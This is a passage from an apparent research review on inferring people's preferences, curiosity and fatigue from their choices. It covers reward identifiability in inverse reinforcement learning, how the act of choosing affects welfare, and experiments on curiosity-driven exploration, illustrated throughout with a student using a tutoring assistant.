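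$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

Now pick any potential Φ, meaning a rule that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,E[\Phi(s')]$$

If the new Q is Q + Φ(s), then the new V is V + Φ(s), because adding the same number to every exponent adds it to the logarithm of the sum. Substituting this V into the first equation gives r + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′)] + γE[Φ(s′)]. The two expected potentials cancel, leaving Q + Φ(s). The equations have only one solution, so Q + Φ(s) is the new Q. Every option in state s gains the same Φ(s), so the choice probabilities don't change. In the student's case, Φ is −2 for being tired tomorrow and 0 elsewhere. This adds 1.8 to the reward for finishing tonight and subtracts 2 from the reward for anything she does tomorrow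 if she is tired.

Shaping is also the only way for two reward functions to produce the same choices in a fixed situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, rearrange the formulas to get

$$r(s,a) = \log P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,E[V(s')]$$

If two reward functions share the same P, subtracting one such equation from the other leaves exactly a shaping term, with Φ equal to the difference between their V's. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can put any function of the state in place of V and get a reward that fits the behavior perfectly. With three levels of tiredness, five of understanding and three buttons, there are 45 rewards to find. There are also 45 choice probabilities, but only 30 are independent because they sum to one in each state. This leaves 15 numbers undetermined, one for each inner state.

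This problem particularly affects goals about inner states. If a person minds being tired, that is a reward attached to a state, and an observer could explain the same choices by shifting some or all of that reward to the actions that lead to the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to states that vary continuously, as tiredness does, and adds that choices don't constrain the rewards in situations the person never reaches. All these proofs assume the observer can see the state, and an assistant that also has to guess how tired the person is can't do better.

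While the situation stays the same, both accounts predict the student's behavior equally well, and an assistant that made tonight's decision for her would do equally well with either. Their predictions differ once the assistant changes how one state leads to the next. Suppose it finds a shorter set of problems that she can finish without being tired tomorrow. If she doesn't mind tiredness, the change is worth nothing to her and she finishes 73 percent of the time, as before. If she minds it a lot, finishing now has an advantage of 2.8 over stopping, and she finishes 94 percent of the time. Much of what an assistant does is change the consequences of actions, so it needs to know the part of the reward that her past choices don't determine.

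This is consistent with an older theorem. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best course of action unchanged in every environment. Their shaping term depends on the state the person actually reaches, so it adjusts when the environment changes. For the student, this term would be a bonus of 1.8 for waking up tired, which disappears once the work stops tiring her. An observer who writes down "finishing is worth 2.8" has attached the bonus to the action instead, so it remains even when the work no longer tires her.

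### How it feels to have the choice

The second result concerns the menu, the set of options a person has. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) builds on an example from Köszegi and Rabin (2008). Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel responsible for leaving her friend with nothing when she could have shared. But she fervently wishes that someone would make the decision for her and give her everything.

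Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the money is worth 5 to her and all of it is worth 10, but guilt takes away 8 if she keeps everything when she could have shared. When she chooses for herself, she gets 5 from sharing and 2 from keeping it all, so she shares. If someone else gave her the whole sum, she would feel no such guilt and would get 10. A helper who studied her choices and then split the money for her would leave her with 5 instead of 10.

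Write U(X, x) for the utility of choosing x from menu X. Her choice x\* from that menu shows that

$$U(X, x^*) \ge U(X, x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

Adding any function of the menu, W(X), to both sides preserves the inequality, so U(X, x) and U(X, x) + W(X) predict the same choice from every menu. But they can rank the menus themselves completely differently. If a person makes softmax errors, the two functions still predict the same choice probabilities, because W(X) is common to all her options and cancels.

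Letting people choose between menus does not always solve this problem. Norma could either divide the money herself or hand the decision to someone who is certain to give her everything. Because she could still share, handing over the decision feels like taking the money, and she would get 2. She prefers to divide it herself and get 5. The observer wrongly concludes that she would be worse off without the chance to share.

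Real people seem to react in a similar way. Bernheim and colleagues asked survey respondents to imagine a charity collector at the door. Among those inclined to give, respondents expected to feel more guilt if they chose not to open the door than if they happened to be out and saw the visit on a doorbell camera, by more than 30 percent of the scale. These answers are about imagined situations, but they count against the common practice of using what people would pay to avoid being asked as a measure of how much they dislike it.

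Perhaps such feelings attach only to the last step of a decision and fade for earlier ones, in which case choices between menus would work after all. Bernheim and colleagues prove that choices can't settle this. They consider decisions in stages, such as picking a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. A level-1 menu M₁ lists dishes, a level-2 menu M₂ lists level-1 menus, and so on up to level J. Utility is

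$$V = u(x) + \pi_1(x, M_1) + \sum_{j=2}^{J} \pi_j(M_{j-1}, M_j)$$

where u is the value of the item itself and each π is the feeling of choosing at that level, which is zero when there is only one option. Their Proposition 1 states that for any such V, and for any other function ũ whatever, some utility function of the same form has ũ in place of u and predicts the same choices at every level up to J.

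A short construction shows why. Suppose that, for each item x, we add the difference u(x) − ũ(x) to the feeling of choosing at the lowest level where the person has more than one option. The total then stays the same whenever she makes a choice at any level. It changes only when someone assigns her x with no choice at any level, and then there is no choice to observe. Adding more levels doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs at the next level up.

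An assistant can ignore W if it only predicts which button the student will click, but not if it decides which buttons to show. Suppose she tries the problem again whether or not there is a button for the full answer. She may like being trusted with the button, or she may spend the evening resisting it. To decide whether to remove the button, the assistant has to compare her utility with and without it, including the difference in W.

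A student who turns the button off herself when a setting allows it, and is glad she did, might still resent an assistant that did it for her, so her choice alone wouldn't show that she wants the assistant to hide it. Another of the surveys asked about a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early. When respondents imagined choosing the penalty themselves, 44.0 percent expected to benefit from it, but the share fell to 19.3 percent when they imagined the government imposing it.

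### Information the observer never had

So far, the observer has known everything about the person's situation except what she wants. Records of real decisions usually leave things out, and the gaps can make good decisions look like errors. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but nobody enters the readings in the dataset.

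Suppose doctors strongly prefer treatment A for some patients and B for others, and make no errors. An observer to whom these patients look similar sees them get B three times out of four. Fitting the softmax formula with β = 1 gives R(B) − R(A) = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. The observer would wrongly conclude that doctors mildly prefer B for everyone and make errors a quarter of the time. A larger dataset would only make the 75 percent estimate more precise.

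The student's assistant is in the same position, since it has no record of whether she was tired or whether her roommate asked her to turn off the light. If she quits early on a quarter of evenings, she may be inconsistent, or she may be responding sensibly to things the assistant can't observe.

Minimum-perturbation IRL, the method that Benac and colleagues propose, estimates how much unseen context the data imply if the people acted well. It starts by fitting one shared reward function to all the recorded episodes. It then freezes that function and gives each episode n its own adjustment z, choosing the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal:

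$$\min \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{mismatch between recorded and optimal actions} \le \zeta$$

The size of z is meaningful only if its scale is fixed. If the reward contained a term φz with φ free, the program could make z arbitrarily small by making φ large. Benac and colleagues therefore spread a limited number of bumps over the space of recorded situations, and z sets how much each bump raises or lowers the reward for each action in nearby situations. The program adds up the sizes of these changes once per episode, so a hidden fact that affects several decisions counts only once.

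| Setting | What the observer sees | Actions matched by the shared reward | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one fork, one hidden fact | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two forks, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two forks, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
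| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care records | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care records | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care records | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the areas around the forks, where the hidden facts matter. The size of the adjustments tracks how much context is missing. One hidden fact requires about the same total adjustment whether it governs one fork or two, and a second fact roughly doubles the total. In the intensive care data, adding features that barely predict treatment leaves the size almost unchanged, while adding the useful ones cuts it by more than half. The adjustments are also largest near the points where the shared reward fails, so they indicate where to look for the missing context.

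The method doesn't recover the missing information. The assistant could infer from a large adjustment on Tuesday evening that something unseen probably mattered on Tuesday, but not whether it was a headache or a phone call. The method also assumes that people act nearly optimally. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that someone who trusts the data more than the doctors should prefer the explanation that the doctors made errors. Assuming near-optimal choices is reasonable for intensive care specialists but less so for a student at eleven at night, whose misclicks the method would count as responses to hidden facts.

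### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot infer a person's goals from her behavior without deciding in advance how rational she is. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation and has to work out p and R from that.

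Any reward function R can fit any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces that behavior. The student's choices are therefore consistent with wanting nothing at all, or with wanting to fail the course. The softmax formula has a small version of the same problem, since β and R appear only as a product. A person with β = 1 who wants the answer makes exactly the same choices as a person with β = −1 who wants to avoid it but reliably acts against her own goal.

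It is natural to reply that such explanations are silly and that the observer should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any such pair determines the behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

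- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does
- the same pair with both signs reversed, so that she always picks what she likes least

A sensible account of a person would have to be longer, because it specifies how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and call it a conjecture. Their argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward, for any true planner and reward, gives an account that is about equally simple and gets everything she wants backward. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in all of them.

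The result rules out inference without any assumptions, but nobody infers goals that way. People judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones, combined with data, will be enough. Assuming that β is positive excludes the student who always acts against her own wishes. It doesn't distinguish wanting the answer from carelessness, and an assistant is much more likely to confuse those two than to accept one of the absurd explanations.

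Evidence about how a person reaches her decision can also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a very strong hand. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. An observer who could see that her calculation used the cards and not Bob's behavior would know she wanted the money, provided he had read the steps correctly. A student's written working gives a tutor similar but more limited evidence.

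### What restores identification

Observing choices in varied environments can resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that observing choices made with the same reward function under two sufficiently different sets of transitions, or two discount factors, usually identifies that function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward into the same shaped reward.

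For the student, the second environment is the shorter problem set. She finishes 73 percent of the time when the set tires her, which gives log-odds of 1, and 94 percent when it doesn't, which gives 2.8. Dividing the difference of 1.8 by the discount of 0.9 gives 2, which is how strongly she wants to avoid being tired. This works only if finishing is worth the same to her in both cases. If the shorter set also teaches her less, the difference reflects both her wish to avoid being tired and the value she places on learning.

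The environments also have to differ enough. If the shorter set still tires her nine times out of ten, she finishes 76 or 77 percent of the time when she minds tiredness and 73 percent when she doesn't, and small errors in estimating those figures would hide the difference. Another option is to compare people who discount the future differently, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when this works. It requires them to share a reward function, but two people are unlikely to dislike being tired equally.

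Economists more often rely on a known constraint. If the observer knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state, say zero, then the earlier formula for r becomes an equation for V alone:

$$V(s) = \gamma\,E[V(s') \mid s, \text{anchor}] - \log P(\text{anchor} \mid s)$$

If the reward for one action, called the anchor, is fixed in advance, a person's choices determine every other reward uniquely. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a newer study of people reading serialized fiction, in which leaving the story has a reward of zero.

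Kang calls the anchor a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the behavior perfectly but can mispredict what happens when the environment changes. Their warning matters more for goals about inner states. If an observer assumes that resting tomorrow is worth zero to the student whether she is fresh or tired, he has already assumed that tiredness itself doesn't bother her, which is what he was trying to find out. Anchors are safer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the reward and used serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. Some predictions are also the same under every reward function that fits the behavior, and an assistant needs no anchor for those.

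An observer can't learn from either remedy how Norma feels about having to choose, because she faces a menu in every environment where she makes a choice. Choices also don't reveal the constant that Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves undetermined. Adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision, so a student who enjoys the whole evening and one who dislikes every minute of it can behave identically. For these goals the observer needs reports or other evidence besides choices, and Bernheim and colleagues' method combines choices with such evidence. What a person says is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. The observer has to assume that the person usually means what she says and has some idea of how she feels.

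## Infer curiosity from what people choose to explore

An observer can learn something about the student's curiosity from her choices, because curious people have to choose which of several things to explore, though he can't tell from them whether she enjoys the evening as a whole. Psychologists study these choices by letting people explore freely and finding which feature of the options best predicts what they choose. An assistant needs to know this feature too. If the student is drawn to whatever is new, she will welcome a change of topic, but if she is drawn to getting better at something, she would rather have another, slightly harder problem on paired data.

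### Five measures of what curiosity seeks

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, define three candidates for a person who takes action a in situation s and arrives in situation s′:

$$\text{novelty} = -\log p(s'), \qquad \text{surprise} = -\log p(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \text{information gain} = D_{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

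Novelty is high if she has rarely been in s′ before, however she got there. Surprise is high if she did not expect this action to lead to s′. Information gain measures how far the experience shifts her estimates of where actions lead. D_KL is the average of log(p_old/p_new), weighted by p_old, and it is zero when her estimates stay the same. Before choosing, she can only calculate the expected information gain, which is the average gain over the results she thinks possible. Belief-dependent rewards, introduced earlier, express the same idea.

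A coin toss can be surprising but provide almost no information. Suppose someone estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). The first toss of an unfamiliar coin carries 1 bit of surprise and shifts her estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, an information gain of 0.085 bits. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, but the gain is only 0.00007 bits. A person who seeks surprise could therefore toss coins forever. AI researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a program that seeks surprise or novelty can get stuck in front of a screen of random images.

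*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of information gain, learning about the current hidden state ("is there milk in my tea?") and learning how the world works ("what does milky tea taste like?"). The student seeks the first kind when she rechecks her typing to learn about this data set, and the second when she runs both tests on invented data to learn how the tests behave.

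The other two measures depend on her performance. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, calculate both from the latest 15 attempts at a task, with y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{competence} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{\text{last }15} y, \qquad \text{learning progress} = \left|\,\bar y_{\text{first }10} - \bar y_{\text{last }9}\,\right|$$

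Learning progress is the absolute value of the recent change in how well she does. Getting worse therefore also counts, on the theory that a learner should return to a skill she is losing. The formula is noisy over so few attempts. On an unlearnable task with two possible answers, she has a 50% chance of being right each time, and luck alone produces an average score of about 0.14, while a task she has mastered scores zero.

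### Choosing among four tasks

In a choice model, each measure serves as an intrinsic reward, meaning a reward for the activity or the learning itself. If m is the value of measure k for task i, the task's utility is

$$U_i = \sum_k w_k\, m_{k,i}$$

The weight w represents how strongly a measure attracts her, and a negative weight means she avoids it. The softmax formula, here with β set to 1, turns the utilities into choice probabilities. Ten and colleagues fit a separate β and then rescale each person's weights, so that only their relative sizes and signs matter.

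Suppose the student has tried tasks A, B and C 20 times each and has never tried D. Her success rate rose from 60 to 62 percent on A, stayed at 20 percent on B and rose from 35 to 50 percent on C. Competence and progress can't be calculated for D, so assume she expects 50 percent success on it and the average progress of the other three. Novelty uses (tries + 1)/64 as each task's frequency so that D's isn't zero.

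| | A: 60% to 62% | B: flat at 20% | C: 35% to 50% | D: never tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (bits) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **6.0** |
| Expected surprise at the result (bits) | 0.96 | 0.72 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Expected information gain about her success rate (bits) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | **0.085** |
| Competence | **0.62** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Learning progress | 0.02 | 0 | **0.15** | 0.057 |

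The information gain here measures only what she would learn about her success rate, which she treats as fixed. Success rates alone don't show how much she could still learn about the rule behind each task, and her improvement on C suggests there is more to learn there. The next table converts some of the measures into choice probabilities, using invented weights.

| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
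| Progress 20 | 6% | 4% | 78% | 12% |
| Competence 5 (she likes succeeding) | 45% | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| Competence −5 (she likes a challenge) | 8% | 64% | 14% | 14% |
| Novelty 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 75% |
| Novelty 0.5 and progress 20 | 3% | 2% | 40% | 55% |

A single choice of C is about nine times as likely under the progress weights as under the novelty weights, but it is weaker evidence for distinguishing progress from a liking for success. A better test comes when she has reached 80 percent on C and stopped improving. Someone who seeks progress then picks C 22 percent of the time, down from 78, while someone who likes succeeding picks it 60 percent of the time, up from 25. Novelty and expected information gain both favor D, so to separate them an experimenter has to offer something that stays new without teaching anything.

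To fit the weights, a researcher searches for the values that maximize L, the product of the probabilities the model gives to each choice a person made. Adding weights to a model never makes its best fit worse, so researchers usually compare models using a penalty for extra weights. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters, and lower values are better. Cross-validation instead fits the weights on some of the people and tests the predictions on the rest.

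### What people chose to explore

Ten and colleagues had 382 people play a game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the food depended on the only feature that varied. The second family added an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features, and in the fourth it was random and so impossible to learn. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 free choices. They earned one dollar however they played. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

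Players expecting a test spent the largest share of their turns, 37 percent, on the random family. Players without a goal spent the largest share of theirs, 33 percent, on the easiest family, yet about 30 percent of these players mastered all three learnable families. A model with both competence and progress had the lowest AIC for 71 percent of the players with a test and 74 percent of those without. Its average AIC was 492, compared with 693 for random choice among four options. This means the model assigned a typical probability of about 38 percent to the family a player chose, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

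The result shows that many people respond to their own progress, but the direction of the response varies. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was 0.06 in the group with a test and 0.08 in the group without, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many players must therefore have had negative weights and moved away from families where their results were changing. Of the players who mainly sought progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly sought low success rates. But Ten and colleagues sorted players by the choices they had made, so seeking progress may not have caused the better results.

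Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, separated the decision to leave an activity from the decision about where to go next. Their 55 adult participants played hide-and-seek with three characters, guessing where along a hedge each would reappear. One character's hiding places scattered widely around a stable spot, another's stayed close to a spot that often moved, and the third fell in between. Players received no reward for good guesses and could switch characters at any time. If e is the distance between the guess and the true place, and ê the distance the player expects, the formulas are

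$$LP_t = e_{t-1} - e_t, \qquad LP^{\text{expected}}_{t+1} = e_t - \hat e_{t+1}, \qquad \hat e_{t+1} = \hat e_t + \alpha\,(e_t - \hat e_t)$$

where α is a learning rate. Players were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. Each standard deviation of extra progress multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.88, and novelty had no significant effect on leaving. Novelty mattered more for where they went next: it multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39 per standard deviation, compared with 1.27 for expected progress, though its influence faded over the game.

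The measure of expected progress can be interpreted another way. Substituting the third formula into the second gives (1 − α)(e_t − ê_t), which is positive whenever the latest miss was worse than the player expected. A player who returns to a character after such a miss may expect to improve, or may want to find out whether the character's hiding place has moved.

The same group then adapted the game for children (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*). They recruited 102 children and analyzed the 87 who had played enough with every character. When switching, the children favored characters that were newer (odds multiplied by 1.34 per standard deviation) or that they could expect to make more progress with (1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.99). Children whose guesses improved over the game tended to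 stay with a character while they were making progress. Children whose guesses did not improve tended to leave when progress was higher and to stay with familiar characters. It is unclear whether staying with the familiar made these children learn less or whether learning less made them stay with the familiar. An assistant that applied a single rule to all the children would misread some of them.

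Modirshanechi and colleagues built a game with a noisy TV, which the other games lacked. Participants moved through a network of 58 pictures by clicking one of three disks under each. They had to reach a goal picture five times, and the three possible goals were worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. The noisy TV was a group of 50 pictures along the way. One disk led to a random picture in the group, and from there two of the three disks led to another random one. Each participant in effect always reached the same goal, so those who found 2 francs had reason to keep searching for a better one, while those who found 4 did not.

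The 57 people in the analysis visited the random pictures more as the first search went on. Those who had found only 2 francs kept returning to them in later rounds without losing interest, and even some of the 4-franc group still explored them. Afterward, 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path to the goal, which suggests they weren't simply lost. The researchers compared versions of one learning program that differed only in their intrinsic reward, fitting them on two thirds of the participants and testing them on the remaining third. The program weighs future money against future intrinsic reward, each expressed as a Q value like those in the previous section. Novelty predicted people's choices best, and information gain came second. With novelty, the program correctly predicted more than 40 percent of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60 percent in the fifth, compared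 with 33 percent by chance.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies tested different sets of rival explanations. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main model, arguing that novelty in their game depends only on past choices, so using it to explain those choices would be circular. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test competence, and they treat measures of progress as a form of information gain. Poli and colleagues tested novelty and progress together and found that both mattered.

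The tasks also differ in ways that could explain the results. In the monster and hidden-character tasks, players got feedback on every guess, so they could notice their progress. In the picture network, players couldn't tell whether a click had brought them closer to a goal, but they could notice an unfamiliar picture. A set of 50 random pictures also stays fairly new for much longer than three or four options do. Finally, the network task paid players for success, and Modirshanechi and colleagues doubt that their finding automatically applies to exploration without rewards.

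This explanation is plausible but untested, because no one in these experiments played more than one of the games. It also doesn't fit neatly with an older experiment by Baranes and others, described by Poli and colleagues, in which adults chose among 64 games and reported their own progress. Their reports did not predict their choices, which depended on difficulty and novelty. People may be guided by progress that they report poorly, or progress may matter less when there are many games still to try.

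The best intrinsic reward for an artificial agent also depends on the environment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Those based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress did best overall, but the best single reward varied between experiments. These rankings measure how useful each reward is to a program, so they aren't evidence of what people want. It seems safest for an assistant to give each measure its own weight and to estimate the weights in the setting where it will use them.

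### Curiosity, later use and comfort

The student may also have reasons other than curiosity for wanting to know why the tests disagree. The explanation could help her in the exam or end her worry that she mistyped something. *How People Decide What They Want to Know* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2020) proposes that people value information for its effects on what they do, how they feel and how they think.

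Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the idea in five studies with 543 people. Participants rated how much they wanted each of 40 pieces of information, such as how their friends would rate their intelligence. They also rated how useful it would be, how they would feel if they knew it and if they never did, and how often they thought about the topic. The model is a weighted sum:

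$$\text{desire to know} = w_1 \cdot \text{usefulness} + w_2 \cdot (\text{feeling if known} - \text{feeling if never known}) + w_3 \cdot \text{frequency of thought}$$

All three motives predicted the desire to know, but their weights depended on the topic. In the first study, the weights for ratings by friends were similar, at 0.11, 0.12 and 0.09. For financial facts, usefulness had a weight of 0.27, against 0.09 for feelings and 0.15 for frequency of thought. Each person's weights were only moderately stable over three weeks. On questions about the self, the correlation between the two measurements was 0.30 for usefulness and a little over 0.5 for the other two motives.

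None of the three ratings directly measures curiosity for its own sake. Frequency of thought comes closest, but a person can think often about her debts without being curious about them. Participants also rated imaginary offers and never had to give anything up for an answer.

An experimenter can remove the first motive by making the information useless. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) showed people two lotteries and let them find out the prize from only one. Participants received both prizes from one randomly selected trial, so nothing they learned could change what they earned. Poli and colleagues removed rewards altogether, and Ten and colleagues paid everyone the same amount, one dollar.

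Ten and colleagues' two groups also explored differently when one expected a test. The average weight on competence was positive (0.26) without the announced test but negative (−0.23) with it, meaning that players who expected the test sought out families they were failing at. The weight on progress hardly differed. An assistant that estimated the student's weights in the week before an exam could therefore be wrong about what she likes to explore in the holidays.

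Even when people can't use information, they may want it for comfort. Someone may ask about a lottery because she hopes for good news. An experimenter can test for this by varying how good the news is likely to be and checking whether people ask more when they expect to like the answer. In the student's case, an assistant could offer the explanation after she has handed in the exercise and knows that she typed everything correctly. If she still wants it, she isn't asking because of the grade or the worry, though she may be thinking of the exam.

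### Recognizing an attempt to find something out

An observer can infer curiosity from how a person carries out an activity, not just from which activity she picks. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed people shaking a closed box to find out either how many coins were inside or what shape an object was. Observers then watched two silent videos of the same person and judged which one showed the person trying to find out the number of coins.

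| Version | Observers' accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Easy task: 5 or 15 coins, sphere or cube | 76.2% |
| Harder task, in which most players made errors | 65.9% |
| Same contents in both rounds | 63.7% |
| Same contents, almost no instructions to observers | 63.7% |

The version with identical contents matters most because it rules out the possibility that observers were only noticing that coins move a box differently than solid objects do. Observers also succeeded with players who guessed wrong, so they were recognizing what a player was trying to learn, whether or not she learned it. When Croom and colleagues asked why people were shaking the boxes, 75 percent of observers mentioned seeking information.

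These observers knew or could guess that the players wanted to learn something. A follow-up, *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024), tested the broader distinction between learning and doing. It used 216 videos of people trying either to find out what was in a box or to do something to its contents, such as shuffle them. A hundred observers could tell the two apart, even when they knew only that some videos showed learning and others doing.

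An assistant sees clicks and typing instead of hands, but it can similarly ask what an action would tell the user, and about what. *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds* (Droop and Bramley, 2022) used this approach in a study with 110 observers. Players moved objects around a simulated world to discover either the objects' masses or a magnet-like force between them. The study used an ideal observer, a program that draws the best possible conclusions from what happens, to calculate how informative a player's actions were about the property in question.

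Suppose the student shuffles the second column of her data and runs both tests again. The test for separate groups gives the same result, because it ignores the order of the column, but the result of the paired test changes. Shuffling doesn't help her finish the exercise, but it is an excellent way to learn why pairing matters. If a student who is curious about pairing does this on 10 percent of evenings and any other student does it on 0.5 percent, seeing it once multiplies the odds that she is curious by 20, which raises the assistant's estimate from 50 percent to about 95 percent. Not seeing it is only weak evidence against curiosity, because even curious students don't do it on most evenings.

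### Checking that the fit returns the right weights

A fitting program will always produce weights, even from choices that contain almost no information about them. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a practical guide to this kind of work, recommend a test called parameter recovery. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* sets it out in four steps:

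1. Estimate the parameters from real people's responses.
2. Simulate responses from people who have exactly those parameters.
3. Fit the model to the simulated responses.
4. Compare the new estimates with the parameters used in the simulation.

For the four tasks above, a standard approximation predicts how the test would turn out. If N is the number of choices and Var(LP) is the variance of learning progress across the tasks, weighted by how often she chooses each, the typical error in the weight on progress is

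$$\text{error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N \cdot \text{Var}(LP)}}$$

If a simulated student with a weight of 20 makes 50 choices in that situation, the variance is 0.0023, so the error is about 3, and two thirds of the fits should give a weight between 17 and 23. If her progress on the four tasks is instead 2, 0, 1 and 1 percentage points, the error rises to about 20, as large as the weight itself. Many fits would then give a weight near or below zero, which would mean that she doesn't care about progress or even dislikes it. An assistant could run this test before offering her any tasks, and choose tasks that differ enough in progress to be informative.

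The weights are also harder to estimate accurately when two measures rise and fall together, as novelty and progress often do, since people tend to improve fastest at what they have just started. A correlation of 0.9 between two measures more than doubles the error in both weights. In the study of four-year-olds, Poli and colleagues checked for such overlap and found that it had increased the errors in their weights by no more than about half.

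Estimates also tend to be less accurate when they are based on fewer choices. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, a study of how people judge their own decisions, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.97 for all six model parameters with 25,000 simulated trials per person, but fell to 0.85 for one parameter with 200 trials. An assistant may see only a few dozen relevant choices in an evening.

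It also matters which parameter a study recovered. Poli and colleagues report a recovery correlation of 0.978 for their adults' game, but that figure is for the learning rate α, which describes how players update their guesses. It doesn't show how precisely the game measures the pull of novelty or progress.

Model recovery applies the same test to the choice between rival measures. The researcher simulates separate groups of people who seek novelty, surprise or information gain, and checks that the comparison identifies each group correctly. Modirshanechi and colleagues did this with 60 simulated participants and recovered the right model every time. This makes it unlikely that novelty won because their method favors it, but the test covers only the models they compared. If people were following some other rule, such as looking for pictures they liked, one of those models would still have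 won.

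## Track fatigue and other drives that change over time

Fitting one set of curiosity weights to a whole evening assumes the student wants the same things at eleven as at nine. As she tires, a problem she would gladly have tried earlier stops being worth the effort, though it may be worth it again after a break. Models of fatigue describe how these changes happen, and much of the experimental work behind them has people squeeze a handle, because researchers can set and measure the force exactly.

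### Fatigue that a short rest removes, and fatigue that it doesn't

In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021), 36 people each chose 216 times between resting for five seconds and squeezing for five seconds. Rest earned 1 credit toward a cash bonus. Squeezing earned 6, 8 or 10 credits and required 30, 39 or 48 percent of the person's maximum grip. There were no breaks, so anyone who wanted to rest had to give up credits.

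In their model, the value of working is

$$SV = R - (RF + UF)\,k\,E^2$$

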